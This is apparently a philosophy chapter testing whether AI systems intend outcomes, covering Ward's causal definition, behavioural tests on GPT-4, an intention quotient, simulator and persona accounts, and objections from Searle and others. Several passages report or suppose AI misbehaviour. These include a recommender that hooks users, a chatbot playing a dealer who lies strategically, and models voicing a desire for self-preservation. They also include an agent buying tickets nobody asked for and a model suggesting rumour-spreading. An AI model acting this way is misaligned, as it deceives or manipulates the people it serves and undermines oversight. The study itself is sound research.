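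Ward's group find two faults in the earlier account of intention. As *The Reasons that Agents Act* restates that account, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it acts in order to influence something and the outcome is the best of those that might result. The group's example is an algorithm that recommends videos and tries to influence how long people watch, doing better the longer they do. The best outcome for the algorithm is that a user falls asleep with the app on, though its recommendations don't affect whether anyone falls asleep. The account therefore implies that the algorithm intends only that people leave the app on while they sleep. The first fault is that the algorithm is said to intend something it can't influence. The second is that it is said not to intend people to watch while awake, which is the purpose of its recommendations.

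### The full definition

To avoid these faults, *The Reasons that Agents Act* specifies when an agent intends an outcome. It describes the agent's situation with a *causal influence model*, which consists of a diagram and equations. The diagram shows a decision, other events, and the agent's utility, with arrows from causes to effects. The equations give how each event depends on its causes. A *setting*, written *e*, specifies how every chance factor turns out. Given a setting and the agent's policy, the equations determine everything that happens.

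An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables *O* in setting *e* if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

E<sub>π</sub>[Σ*U*] ≤ E<sub>π̂</sub>[Σ*U*, with *Y* fixed as under π in the settings *W*].

The symbols mean the following:

- π̂ comes from a reference set of policies that the agent could have followed instead.
- Σ*U* is the agent's total utility, and E is its average over all the settings, weighted by their probability.
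- *Y* is a set of variables that includes all those in *O*.
- *W* says in which settings we fix each variable in *Y*. For the variables in *O*, these must include *e*.
- “Fixed as under π” means that in those settings the variable takes the value it would have had if the agent had followed π, even though the agent now follows π̂. In all other settings, it follows its usual equation.

The left side is what the agent can expect from its own policy. The right side is what it could expect from a different policy if certain results of its own policy happened anyway. If the right side is at least as large, those results explain why the agent preferred its own policy to the other one.

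The test also requires that neither *Y* nor any of the sets of settings in *W* be larger than necessary. Otherwise we could fix every variable in every setting, and any alternative would do as well as what the agent did. Alice would then count as intending to get the newsletter, and Bob as intending to destroy the car.

Limiting the settings excludes lucky results. In another of the paper's examples, a spy sends enemy submarines false signals that lead them into minefields. One day the signal fails, but a submarine enters a minefield by chance. The spy wanted this, but it would have happened whatever he did. Fixing the result in that setting doesn't improve any of his alternatives, so he didn't intentionally cause it.

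### The recommender and the sleeping user

We can apply the definition to the video app. Half its users want comedy and half want drama, and the algorithm has data on which each user wants. It can recommend comedy, drama or something addictive. Users watch a video if it is the kind they want or if it is addictive. The algorithm gets a utility of 1 if they watch and 0 if they don't.

Suppose it always recommends addictive videos, and we compare this with always recommending comedy:

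| Policy | User wants comedy | User wants drama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always addictive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always comedy, but drama fans watch anyway | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If drama fans were certain to watch anyway, recommending comedy would do as well as recommending addictive videos. Without that guarantee, comedy averages only 0.5, and no guarantee is needed for comedy fans. So the algorithm intentionally causes drama fans to watch. The same reasoning, with drama as the alternative instead of comedy, shows that it also intentionally causes comedy fans to watch.

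The result depends on which alternatives we consider. The algorithm could also have recommended whatever each user wanted, which earns 1 with nothing fixed. If that were the only alternative in the reference set, the algorithm wouldn't meet the definition of intending anyone to watch.

By the same calculation, an algorithm that gives people what they want also intends them to watch. The test distinguishes this helpful algorithm from the manipulative one only if we add a variable for whether the user is hooked. The helpful algorithm doesn't hook anyone, but the manipulative one intends to hook drama fans as a means of getting them to watch, because always recommending comedy would again earn 1 if they were certain to be hooked anyway.

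The same test can be applied to the sleeping user. Suppose 40% of users want comedy, 40% want drama and 20% fall asleep with the app on, and each sleeper earns the algorithm 2. Addictive videos then earn 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2 on average, and comedy earns 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8. Fixing the result for drama fans raises comedy's average to 1.2, as before. Fixing it for sleepers changes neither average, because their apps stay on whatever the algorithm recommends. The algorithm therefore intends drama fans to watch but doesn't intend sleepers to leave the app on, so the test avoids both faults of the earlier account.

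Ward's group prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision caused that outcome according to its own model of the world. An agent therefore can't intentionally cause something it believes it can't affect.

They also show that we can sometimes rule out an intention from the diagram alone. An agent can intend an outcome only if arrows lead from its decision to the outcome and from the outcome to the agent's utility. In Bob's diagram, an arrow leads from the fire to Alice's car, but none leads from the car to anything he cares about. Even when both sets of arrows are present, the agent may not intend the outcome.

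Ward's definition gives an odd result when an agent has a backup. In an example Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use to explain causation, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle. If she hadn't, Billy would have thrown his and broken it. They conclude that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break. But suppose all she wants is a broken bottle, and she knows about Billy. The bottle would have broken whatever she did, so by Ward's definition she didn't break it intentionally. That seems wrong, since she aimed at it and hit it. The same problem arises for a booking agent that knows a colleague will buy the ticket if it fails.

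### Testing the system from outside

So far we have assumed that we know what an agent believes and wants, which we don't for most AI systems. Ward's group therefore also give a behavioural version. They treat the system as a rule Γ that takes a description of the environment and returns the policy the system would follow there. If *M* is the actual environment and *M*′ is the same environment with certain outcomes fixed, the system intended those outcomes if

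Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*′),

again with no more outcomes or settings fixed than necessary. In other words, we guarantee an outcome and see whether the system does something different.

They prove that the two versions agree under two assumptions. The first is that the system is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it finds the best policy for its goals however we alter the environment. The second is that the system keeps its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative, so it switches if the two are tied.

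In the video app example, once drama fans are certain to watch, addictive videos and comedy both earn 1. Because of this tie, the algorithm could keep recommending addictive videos, and the behavioural test would then miss an intention that exists under the original definition. The test works better when the action has a drawback. For example, if the user already has a seat, a second ticket wastes £32, so a booking agent whose goals include saving money has a reason to stop.

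No language model is robustly optimal. Ward's group argue that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, comes close because it adapts to many kinds of task, so their theorem “approximately applies”, though they acknowledge that it is unclear how far the assumption of robust optimality holds for language models. But the proof covers only systems that always find the best policy. A model that usually adapts well could still fail to adapt to the change a researcher uses to test it, and the proof gives no limit on how often this would happen.

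### Coins, bananas and painkillers

Ward's group first apply the test to CoinRun, a video game where an agent must collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the far right. When the coin was directly in front of this agent, it still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough on its own to explain its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it passes the test.

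Putting a coin within reach doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it, though, so a stricter test would give the agent the coin at the start. Also, no one checked whether the first agent intended to get the coin together with something else, because testing every combination of outcomes would take too long.

They then tried the test on GPT-4. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether he should chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew an aspirin if he wasn't allergic. Ward's group take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek medical help.

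In another demonstration, they instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user suggested a banana, it agreed, but if he suggested an apple, it kept hinting. When they also told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first got him to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana". These are individual conversations, so they show how the test works but not how consistently GPT-4 behaves.

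In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), Ward, Yang and colleagues ran the test on a larger scale, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. They used GPT-4 to write multiple-choice questions. In one, a user has a headache, and the model might choose to suggest a painkiller. They then added that the user had already taken one. If the model switched to another helpful answer, such as resting in a quiet room, they counted it as having intended to help. GPT-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and the largest Llama and Mistral models came close to a perfect score, while the smallest models scored lowest.

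This may show only that larger models understand the questions better. Anyone who knows what a painkiller is can see that it makes little sense to recommend one to someone who has just taken it.

Their questions about unethical means show another problem with the scores. In one, a user wants a better job, but the only suitable one is her boss's, and a model can suggest spreading rumours about the boss. The researchers then dropped the condition that only the boss's job would do. A model counted as intending something unethical if it suggested the rumours only when they were needed. Llama-13b-chat had the lowest score for such intentions, but it usually chose the unethical answer in both versions. Its low score gives little reassurance, because it would recommend unethical behaviour even when there was nothing to gain from it.

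The maze study comes close to applying the test to a newer model, though it was designed for another purpose. GPT-OSS-20B always fetched the key when it needed the key to open the door, but fetched it in only 17% of runs when the door was removed. By Ward's test, it had mostly fetched the key to get past the door. A definition under which the system either changes its policy or doesn't cannot describe the remaining 17% well.

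*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also adopts the definition, but applies it to how people design a system. If an algorithm has a certain structure because that structure causes some outcome, the outcome counts as intentional. This tells us what the designers intended. A lock is built the way it is because that keeps thieves out, but the lock itself doesn't intend to keep anyone out.

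### Does adapting show an intention?

A thermostat also passes the behavioural test. It leaves the boiler off if something else is certain to keep the room warm, so by this test it intended the room to be warm. Ward's group accept that the test covers “a very broad range of systems”. They say the test is more appropriate the better we can describe a system as a rational agent, which makes intention a matter of degree, much as belief is in Dennett's intentional stance.

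Requiring a system to be robustly optimal excludes the thermostat only if our model of the environment is detailed enough. If the model contains only the boiler and the temperature of the room, the thermostat always does the best thing. But if we add a lamp that heats its sensor, the thermostat will leave the room cold. The booking agent could cope with many more kinds of change, such as a cancelled train, an expired card or a meeting moved to the afternoon. We seem to learn more from how many kinds of change a system can handle than from whether it passes a single test.

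A system's behaviour can also change by chance. Suppose the booking agent picks the 8:15 with 60% probability and the 8:20 with 40%. If we run it twice without changing anything, it will choose different trains 48% of the time. A researcher who ran it once before and once after guaranteeing an outcome could easily mistake a chance difference for evidence of an intention.

There are at least two ways to deal with this. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes a "simple semantics", in which we find out what a model would have answered to a different prompt by giving it that prompt. This method doesn't require access to the model's workings, but we have to run both prompts many times and compare how often the model gives each answer.

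*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes another method from Chatzi and colleagues that treats the randomness as a separate cause. The model gives every possible token a score, and the program adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If we keep the random numbers and change only the prompt, any difference in the answer comes from the prompt. Ward, Yang and colleagues avoided most of the problem by setting the models to use as little randomness as possible.

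### When the test changes the system

Researchers usually guarantee an outcome for a language model by adding a sentence to its prompt, which may give the model more information than they meant to. In one of Ward's demonstrations, GPT-4 translated a French text containing dangerous instructions at a user's request. When the user added that he already knew how to make the thing the text described, and named it, GPT-4 refused. The name may have alerted GPT-4 to the danger, but because its behaviour changed when the outcome was guaranteed, the test seems to show that it had intended to teach him something dangerous.

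Ward's group offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, in which case it hadn't intended to teach him anything dangerous. Or it may have recognised the text but was trying to be helpful, and the user's remark may then have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case it may have intended to tell him how to make the thing. We can't tell from the test which explanation is right.

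Researchers could make a better comparison by naming the dangerous thing in both prompts but saying in only one that the user already knew how to make it. If GPT-4 refused both times, the name would have made the difference, rather than the user's existing knowledge.

The problem may be more widespread than this example suggests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that context easily changes what a language model believes, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If we tell the booking agent that a colleague has already bought the ticket, it may believe us, or it may take the sentence as the start of a story in which it has nothing left to do. A better test would put a real ticket in the user's account and let the agent find it. The network would still receive this evidence as text, but of the same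 kind the agent relies on in its ordinary work.

### Whose model of the world?

The test also assumes that the researcher and the system understand the situation in the same way. Suppose we tell the booking agent that a friend will drive the user to Leeds by ten, and it still buys the ticket. We might wrongly conclude that it didn't intend to get her to Leeds, when it may not believe us or may not connect the friend's car with the purpose of the ticket.

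Ward's group discuss a similar case. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. A diagram of what really happened would show the swerve killing the uncle, but in Louis's own model the pedestrian is a stranger. Louis didn't kill his uncle intentionally, because nothing in his model connects running over the pedestrian with his uncle's death.

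The definition handles Louis's case only because he was mistaken, so it doesn't solve the general problem of deviant causal chains. Davidson's climber knew exactly what would happen if he loosened his grip. The question in his case is whether the shaking of his hands counted as a decision, and the definition assumes that a decision was made.

Even with a correct diagram, the answer can depend on how finely the diagram divides events. In the loop case, if a single variable covers hitting the man on the track and killing him, then the man at the lever intends to kill him. If the collision and the death are separate variables, he intends only the collision, because it would stop the trolley even if the man on the track survived. Most people would find that a weak defence. So we have to decide which differences between outcomes matter before we can say what a system intends, and we can't derive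 that decision from the mathematics.

Finally, the test doesn't show where a goal came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. It argues that the same behaviour is compatible with an objective that comes entirely from outside, and that no known experiment with deceptive models settles the question. If GPT-4 wanted the user to say “banana”, the prompt gave it that goal. On Davidson's account, a goal's origin doesn't matter for intention, but it does matter for showing that a model has a deceptive purpose of its own.

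### Measuring how hard a system tries

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, takes a different approach. It measures how close a system comes to doing everything it can to bring about an outcome. It describes the system's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. For a given state and outcome, we calculate three probabilities:

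- *P*<sub>max</sub>, the chance of the outcome if the system did its best to bring it about.
- *P*<sub>min</sub>, the chance if it did its best to avoid it.
- *P*<sub>π</sub>, the chance with the policy it actually follows.

From these we get

agency = *P*<sub>max</sub> − *P*<sub>min</sub>

intention quotient = (*P*<sub>π</sub> − *P*<sub>min</sub>) / (*P*<sub>max</sub> − *P*<sub>min</sub>).

Agency here means only how much difference the system could make. Suppose the booking agent could give the user a 90% chance of reaching Leeds by ten if it tried its best, and a 10% chance if it tried to prevent this. Its actual policy gives her an 80% chance. Its agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its intention quotient is (0.8 − 0.1)/0.8, or about 0.88. If a rail strike meant that she had almost no chance whatever the agent did, its agency would be near zero and we could infer very little from the quotient.

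Cano Córdoba tested this on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian. He had programmed the car to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it could. But the road was wet and a parked truck blocked the view, so the car had little control over what happened. Its quotient was 0.73 and its agency only 0.18, which he treated as too little evidence of an intention to hit the pedestrian. He then varied the slipperiness of the road, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 versions of the accident, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the agency 0.50, just enough to meet his standard for evidence of that intention.

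He compared this car with two others. A cautious one had a quotient of 0.14. A reckless one, which ignored the pedestrian completely, had a quotient of 0.53 after 100 versions, too close to the middle for a verdict. The cars rank in the order we would expect, but he designed them himself and describes his thresholds as arbitrary. He says experiments with people are needed to find out whether the quotient matches their judgements.

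Unlike Ward's test, the quotient can express degrees, so it can handle a system that changes its behaviour in only some runs. It also doesn't require the system to be optimal. But someone has to list the states and their probabilities, which is possible for one street and much harder for a booking agent that can visit any website.

More seriously, the quotient doesn't separate aims from side effects. If burning the garage was certain to destroy Alice's car, and not burning it would have kept the car safe, then Bob made the car's destruction as likely as he could. His quotient for destroying it is 1, the same as for getting the money. Ward's definition gives a better answer because it depends on whether Bob would still have started the fire if something else had wrecked the car.

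Changing the circumstances could help here too. If Alice had parked in the next street, Bob would have burned his garage and left her car alone, although he could easily have burned the car too. His quotient for the car would then be 0. But the thesis's automatic methods for generating alternative cases keep only those that still end in the harm, so they would exclude this one.

The quotient also doesn't take into account what the system believes. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a self-driving car that misreads 30 km/h speed limit signs as 80. The car speeds up whenever it sees one, so the quotient suggests that it intends to break the limit, when it is trying to obey it. He replies that the car is just as dangerous to other road users as one that speeds on purpose. That may be a good reason to hold the manufacturer responsible, but it doesn't make the speeding intentional. Ward's original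 definition would get this case right if someone could first find out what the car took the sign to mean.

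## How a model trained to predict text simulates an agent

Ward's test and Cano Córdoba's quotient are both meant to identify the aims of a single system. But a language model is first trained only to predict text, which was written by millions of people with very different aims. If the booking agent behaves as though it wants a cheap ticket, it may have learned this behavior from the writing of people who wanted cheap tickets.

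### Why prediction rewards guessing at aims

Suppose a message reads "There's a 7:40 for £51 and an 8:15 for £32. I'll take the". Some people who write this want to arrive early, and others want to save money. Say there are equal numbers of each, and nine out of ten pick the train that suits their aim. A model that knows nothing else about the writer can do no better than give each train 50%. Now suppose the message began "I'm broke this month", which makes it 90% likely that the writer wants to save money. The probability of "8:15" is then

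0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Over many such messages, a model that gives "8:15" 82% will have a lower average loss than one that stays at 50%, so training favours it. In general,

*p*(next words | text so far) = Σ *p*(next words | writer's state, text so far) × *p*(writer's state | text so far),

where the sum covers every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions that the writer might have. A model that is better at guessing the writer's state can therefore make better predictions.

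But a network doesn't have to calculate the sum in this way. It might only have learned that the cheaper of two fares tends to follow the word "broke". Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models sometimes do more than this, and makes two claims:

- *Models infer mental states.* While predicting the next word, a model sometimes forms approximate, partial representations of what the writer, or someone the text mentions, believes, wants and intends.
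- *Those representations shape the text.* They affect what the model generates in the way that an agent's own states affect what she writes.

Andreas illustrated both claims with a toy encyclopedia whose authors disagreed. A third of them believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by a single author, without labeling the articles by author.

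The articles the network then generated were mostly consistent. About a third fitted an author of the first type, a third fitted the second, and the rest fitted only an author who believed everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network from its average state for articles by the first type, it generated articles of that type 89% of the time.

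Andreas points out that the network as a whole was not an agent, since it didn't keep to one view of the world from one article to the next. The authors in this experiment had beliefs but no aims, because they listed facts at random. For evidence about aims, Andreas relied on an experiment by other researchers, who added a prompt in which a careful "Professor Smith" answered questions. The share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. So describing an aim can change the text, but the researchers didn't look for a state inside the network that represented the aim.

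More recent work has looked inside much larger models. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports patterns of activity that control a model's character traits, which supports Andreas's claim that a representation of the speaker shapes the text. But having a trait, such as a tendency to flatter people, isn't the same as aiming at a particular outcome. Anthropic's 2026 experiment comes closer to showing such an aim, because swapping the representations of the words "repeat" and "switch" reversed a choice the model was about to make.

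### Simulators and characters

If one network can represent the aims of many different writers, it is unclear whether the network has any aims itself. In 2022 a writer known as Janus proposed calling such a network a *simulator* and the characters it portrays *simulacra*. On this account, the network is related to its characters much as the laws of physics are to a student taking an exam. The laws govern everything the student does, but only the student has knowledge and aims, and only the student can get a question wrong.

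One network can write both a swindler and the detective chasing him, and prediction training doesn't reward it for helping either character succeed. If stories like this usually end with an arrest, a good predictor will write an arrest, however cleverly the swindler plans.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply this idea to chatbots. They suggest that the simplest way to describe a chatbot is as playing a role, though it is more like someone improvising than an actor who has studied a part in advance. Many characters might fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some out. Shanahan and colleagues call this range of possible characters a "superposition".

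They say that it is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath the characters, so they think it makes little sense to say that a chatbot literally has beliefs or intentions, though it can play characters who have them. This conclusion is the weakest part of their argument, because a network with no true voice might still have states that function as intentions. A functionalist would want to know what the network's states do before denying that it has intentions.

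The role-play account does predict what will happen, though, if we ask a chatbot the same question many times. If the chatbot is making things up, its answers will vary widely. If it is playing an honest character but has outdated information, it will keep giving the same wrong answer. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might always name France as the champions.

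A dishonest character is harder to identify. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that plays a crooked car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the chatbot can't lie at random. It has to lie about what each buyer doesn't know, as someone trying to overcharge for the car would, so it lies to the first buyer about the age and to the second about the mileage. Someone who posed as both buyers could catch it lying.

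### Twenty questions

In a game of twenty questions, a person might think of a teapot and answer yes-or-no questions about it while the other player tries to work out what it is. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot asked to think of an object just gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without picking an object.

They suggest a way to show this. The user gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot says it was a teapot. The user then has the program generate that last answer again from the same conversation. Sometimes the chatbot will name a different object, such as a vase, that also fits all the earlier answers. This shouldn't happen if it had settled on a teapot at the start.

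*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns a shorter version of the game into a web app so that students can see this for themselves. It compares the chatbot to the players in a "surprise version" described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler. In that version, the players secretly agree not to choose an object, and each can give any answer as long as some object still fits all the answers.

The reruns show that the chatbot hadn't committed itself to an object, in Bratman's sense, even if it said it had one in mind. They don't show that its answers are unintentional, because Wheeler's players answer each question on purpose although none of them has an object in mind.

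Even if the chatbot named a teapot every time, that wouldn't prove it had committed to one, since "teapot" might just be the most probable answer. The chatbot could also lean towards several objects without settling on one, as Claude did with "rabbit" and "habit" when it planned a rhyme.

### Keeping a secret word

Models that reason before they answer might do better, because they can pick an object in their private chain of thought. But chat programs normally discard this reasoning after each turn. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. In one task, a model had to choose a secret word, and a player guessed its letters. In the other, it played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis.

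After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word or illness, using five candidates that fitted the conversation, including the one it had revealed. The model passed if it confirmed only that one and hadn't already given it away. They ran each task 50 times with each model, with these pass rates:

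| Model | Hangman, reasoning discarded | Hangman, reasoning kept | Patient, reasoning discarded | Patient, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

Without their earlier reasoning, the models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS-20B usually denied every candidate, while GPT-OSS-120B often confirmed several different words in Hangman. When playing a patient, Qwen3-32B tended to reveal its illness, which may be why keeping its reasoning hardly helped it in that role.

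The models didn't need to keep all their reasoning. When the program had them rewrite a short set of private notes at every turn, they passed 76% to 100% of the Hangman games. Memory systems that mainly store and retrieve the public conversation didn't help, with pass rates of 0% to 14%.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model needs information outside the public conversation to play properly. Suppose the board shows "ca_", so the word could be "cat" or "car", and the player guesses "t". The right answer is yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "car". But a model that sees only the public conversation has the same information in both cases, so its probability of answering yes must be the same. It can't reliably give the right answer in both cases, even if it chooses its answers at random.

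The proof assumes that the model could have chosen either word. If it always chose "cat", or worked out the same word each time from the player's opening message, it could play consistently without any private record. The low scores show that these models couldn't do this reliably.

So a language model can keep a commitment if the program around it records what the model chose. The commitment then belongs to the model and the record together, as it did with the booking agent and its plan file. Keeping a commitment is easier for the booking agent than for a Hangman player, because the agent's plan doesn't have to be secret.

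Sticking to a word when asked about it is only part of having a plan. Researchers could also change the word in the model's notes, as with the plan file, and see whether its answers about letters change to match.

### How later training selects a character

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models that had been through only the first stage of training. They were unsure how well their account would apply after reinforcement learning, and thought the distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down.

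Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training selects and refines one of the characters the network can already simulate, a helpful assistant. People who use an AI assistant are dealing with this character, which Marks and colleagues compare to a character in a story.

We can understand this selection in the same way as the guess about the writer who was broke, because each training conversation is evidence of what the assistant is like. A forum post, *LLMs roleplay characters*, argues that most developers decide how they want the assistant to behave and leave the model to infer what kind of person would behave that way.

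This would explain some odd behaviour. According to Anthropic's short summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, Claude once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. There is no obvious reason to train a model to promise this. But a helpful colleague in a story might well offer to bring snacks, so a character drawn from human writing could easily do the same.

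If this account is right, any aims in the system belong to the assistant. We could then predict what the system will do by asking what such a character would want. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about AI systems in these human terms.

But reinforcement learning also rewards results. When developers reward completed bookings, bungled ones score badly even if they are realistic. The training strengthens whatever in the network leads to a completed booking, which may not be part of the assistant's character.

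On a rival account, the network has goals of its own and plays the assistant to achieve them. Shanahan and colleagues rejected this idea of a "Machiavellian entity" behind the characters. Their view is convincing for a network trained only to predict text, because that training never rewards the network for the effects of its output. Reinforcement learning does, which removes one reason for thinking that the network has no goals but isn't evidence that it has any.

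A model's statements about its goals don't show whether it has those goals or is playing a character that does. Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments by Perez and others in which some kinds of training with human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. The training may have led the models to play a character who fears being shut down, as many characters in science fiction do, or it may have given the models themselves a goal that they would pursue in any role.

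Researchers could test this by changing the model's role. Suppose developers reward the booking agent for completed bookings, and it starts buying tickets for people who only asked about fares. Researchers could then have the same network play a clerk whose job is to talk people out of travelling. If the unwanted purchases stopped, they probably came from the assistant's character. If the clerk kept buying tickets, something outside the character would be responsible, though it might be a habit rather than a goal. GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys could be such a habit, but the maze study didn't test whether it persisted in other roles.

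### What a faithful simulation would need

An artist can draw rain over Leeds on a map without knowing anything about the weather. A weather simulation has to calculate the rain from things like temperature, pressure and moisture. Similarly, a model can write "He wanted a cheap ticket, so he tried the 8:15" just because sentences like this are common. To simulate someone buying the ticket intentionally, a system would need states that do the work of his aims and expectations:

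- *A goal.* Some state has to represent the user being in Leeds by ten, and it has to persist while the plans for getting her there change.
- *An expected outcome.* Before the system pays, it has to represent what paying will probably lead to, such as a confirmation email. If no email arrives, the system can then register that something has gone wrong.
- *A choice of means.* The system has to choose the 8:15 because it expects that train to get the user to Leeds in time. If it learns that the 8:15 will stop short at Wakefield, it should look for another train, however cheap the ticket is.
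- *Adjustment after failure.* If the 8:15 sells out, the system has to try something else that serves the same goal. It should stop when the user has a ticket or when she can no longer get to Leeds in time.

These are stricter than some definitions of an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt their actions. The ticket reseller's pricing program does this during training, when it learns by trial and error to undercut its rivals. But it may not represent the rivals' closure as a goal or expect them to close.

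As with Davidson's beliefs and desires, it isn't enough for a system to have these states. They also have to produce the purchase.

Researchers will find it hard to test whether a model adjusts after failure when it writes the whole scene, because it also writes the rail company's replies. The train sells out only if the model writes that it does, and the model can always write that the next one has a seat. When the booking agent sends an order to a real server, the reply comes from outside the model. Researchers can have the server reject the payment, change the fare or cancel the train, and see whether the agent finds another way to get the user to Leeds by ten.

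## Whether a simulated intentional action is an intentional action

Suppose the booking agent has a goal, expects an outcome, chooses its means and adjusts when they fail, and all this leads it to buy the 8:15 from a real server. Someone could still object that it has only simulated a person who buys a ticket on purpose. The objection has five steps:

1. A language model simulates people who have intentions.
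2. Simulating a thing doesn't produce that thing. A simulated storm makes nothing wet.
3. So simulating an intention doesn't produce an intention.
4. Nobody acts intentionally without having some intention.
5. So a system that only simulates intentions doesn't act intentionally.

Searle used the storm example in the same paper as the Chinese room. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) adds that even a perfect simulation of a kidney does not filter blood.

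### Storms and sums

The second step is true of storms and kidneys, but not of everything. If we enter 17 × 3 into a laptop program that simulates a pocket calculator, it shows 51, and it has really multiplied the numbers. A storm has to involve water, whereas a multiplication only has to get from the right numbers to the right answer by the right kind of steps, and systems made of many different materials can do that.

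A neural network can also learn to add, rather than only appear to. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network got every sum in its training examples right but did badly on new ones, so it had only memorised answers. After 10,000 passes through the examples, it had learned to add by a general method that also worked on new sums, and it then lost the parts that stored the memorised answers. If we had tested the network only on familiar sums, we could have mistaken its early memorisation for addition.

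Searle would object that a calculator multiplies only because people read its marks as numbers. If he is right, the example doesn't support the claim that the booking agent acts intentionally. But the reason would be that the agent's states have only derived intentionality, not that the agent is a simulation.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) gives a similar reply about consciousness. It accepts that neither a film nor a written description of a brain is conscious. But it argues that a running system could be conscious if its parts affect one another in the ways that matter in a brain, including how they would respond if someone interfered with them. We can apply the same standard to intention. A film of a woman buying a ticket for the 8:15 would show her buying it even if the rail company had cancelled the train, whereas the booking agent would look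 for another train.

Critics reply that this is the wrong thing to copy. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) sides with Searle and with Lerchner, another critic of computational theories of mind, who warns of an "abstraction fallacy", the mistake of confusing a formal description of a system with its physical nature. On this view, a machine could have a mind, but only if it had the right physical dynamics, and running the right program isn't enough. To argue on these grounds that the booking agent lacks intentions, though, a critic would have to say which physical property an intention needs, as a storm needs water.

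### What kind of thing an intention is

On a functional view, a simulated intention can be a real one, just as a simulated calculation is a real calculation. If a state in the booking agent plays the role of an intention, it is an intention, even if the agent learned to have such states by imitating people. Dennett reaches much the same conclusion, but his test is whether we can predict a system's behaviour well by attributing intentions to it.

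Others think intention requires consciousness. Searle later argued that a state can be about something in its own right only if it could, in principle, become conscious. On this view, a woman asleep on Wednesday can still intend to go to Leeds on Friday, because she could bring the plan to mind. But if nothing in the booking agent could ever be conscious, it intends nothing, however well its plan guides it. We would then need to know whether the agent could be conscious before we could say whether it bought the ticket on purpose, and nobody knows how to find that out.

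A third view is that only a living body with needs can have intentions. The philosopher Hans Jonas traced purpose to metabolism. An organism has to keep taking in matter and energy or it dies, so things can go well or badly for it. Nothing goes badly for the booking agent if the user misses her meeting. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) also traces people's desires to their needs as living, social creatures, but he is open to the possibility of robots with needs of their own.

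Having needs helps to explain why anyone cares about anything, but it's less clear that each intention has to serve a need. A hunger striker intends to go without food even though her body needs it. A defender of the view that intentions require needs can answer that she is still a creature with something to lose. But the defender would then have to explain why a creature must have something to lose in order to aim at an outcome, and not only to care about it.

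### Character, model and system

“Did it mean to buy the ticket?” could be any of three questions:

- Does the character, the “I” in “I've booked your seat”, intend to buy it?
- Does the model intend to portray that character?
- Does the whole system, with its tools and stored text, buy the ticket intentionally?

Keeling and Street make a case that characters have intentions by comparing them with characters in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, and another player, Callum, can predict what the Queen will do from her desire to keep order at court. If being predictable in this way is all it takes to have a mind, the Queen seems to have one.

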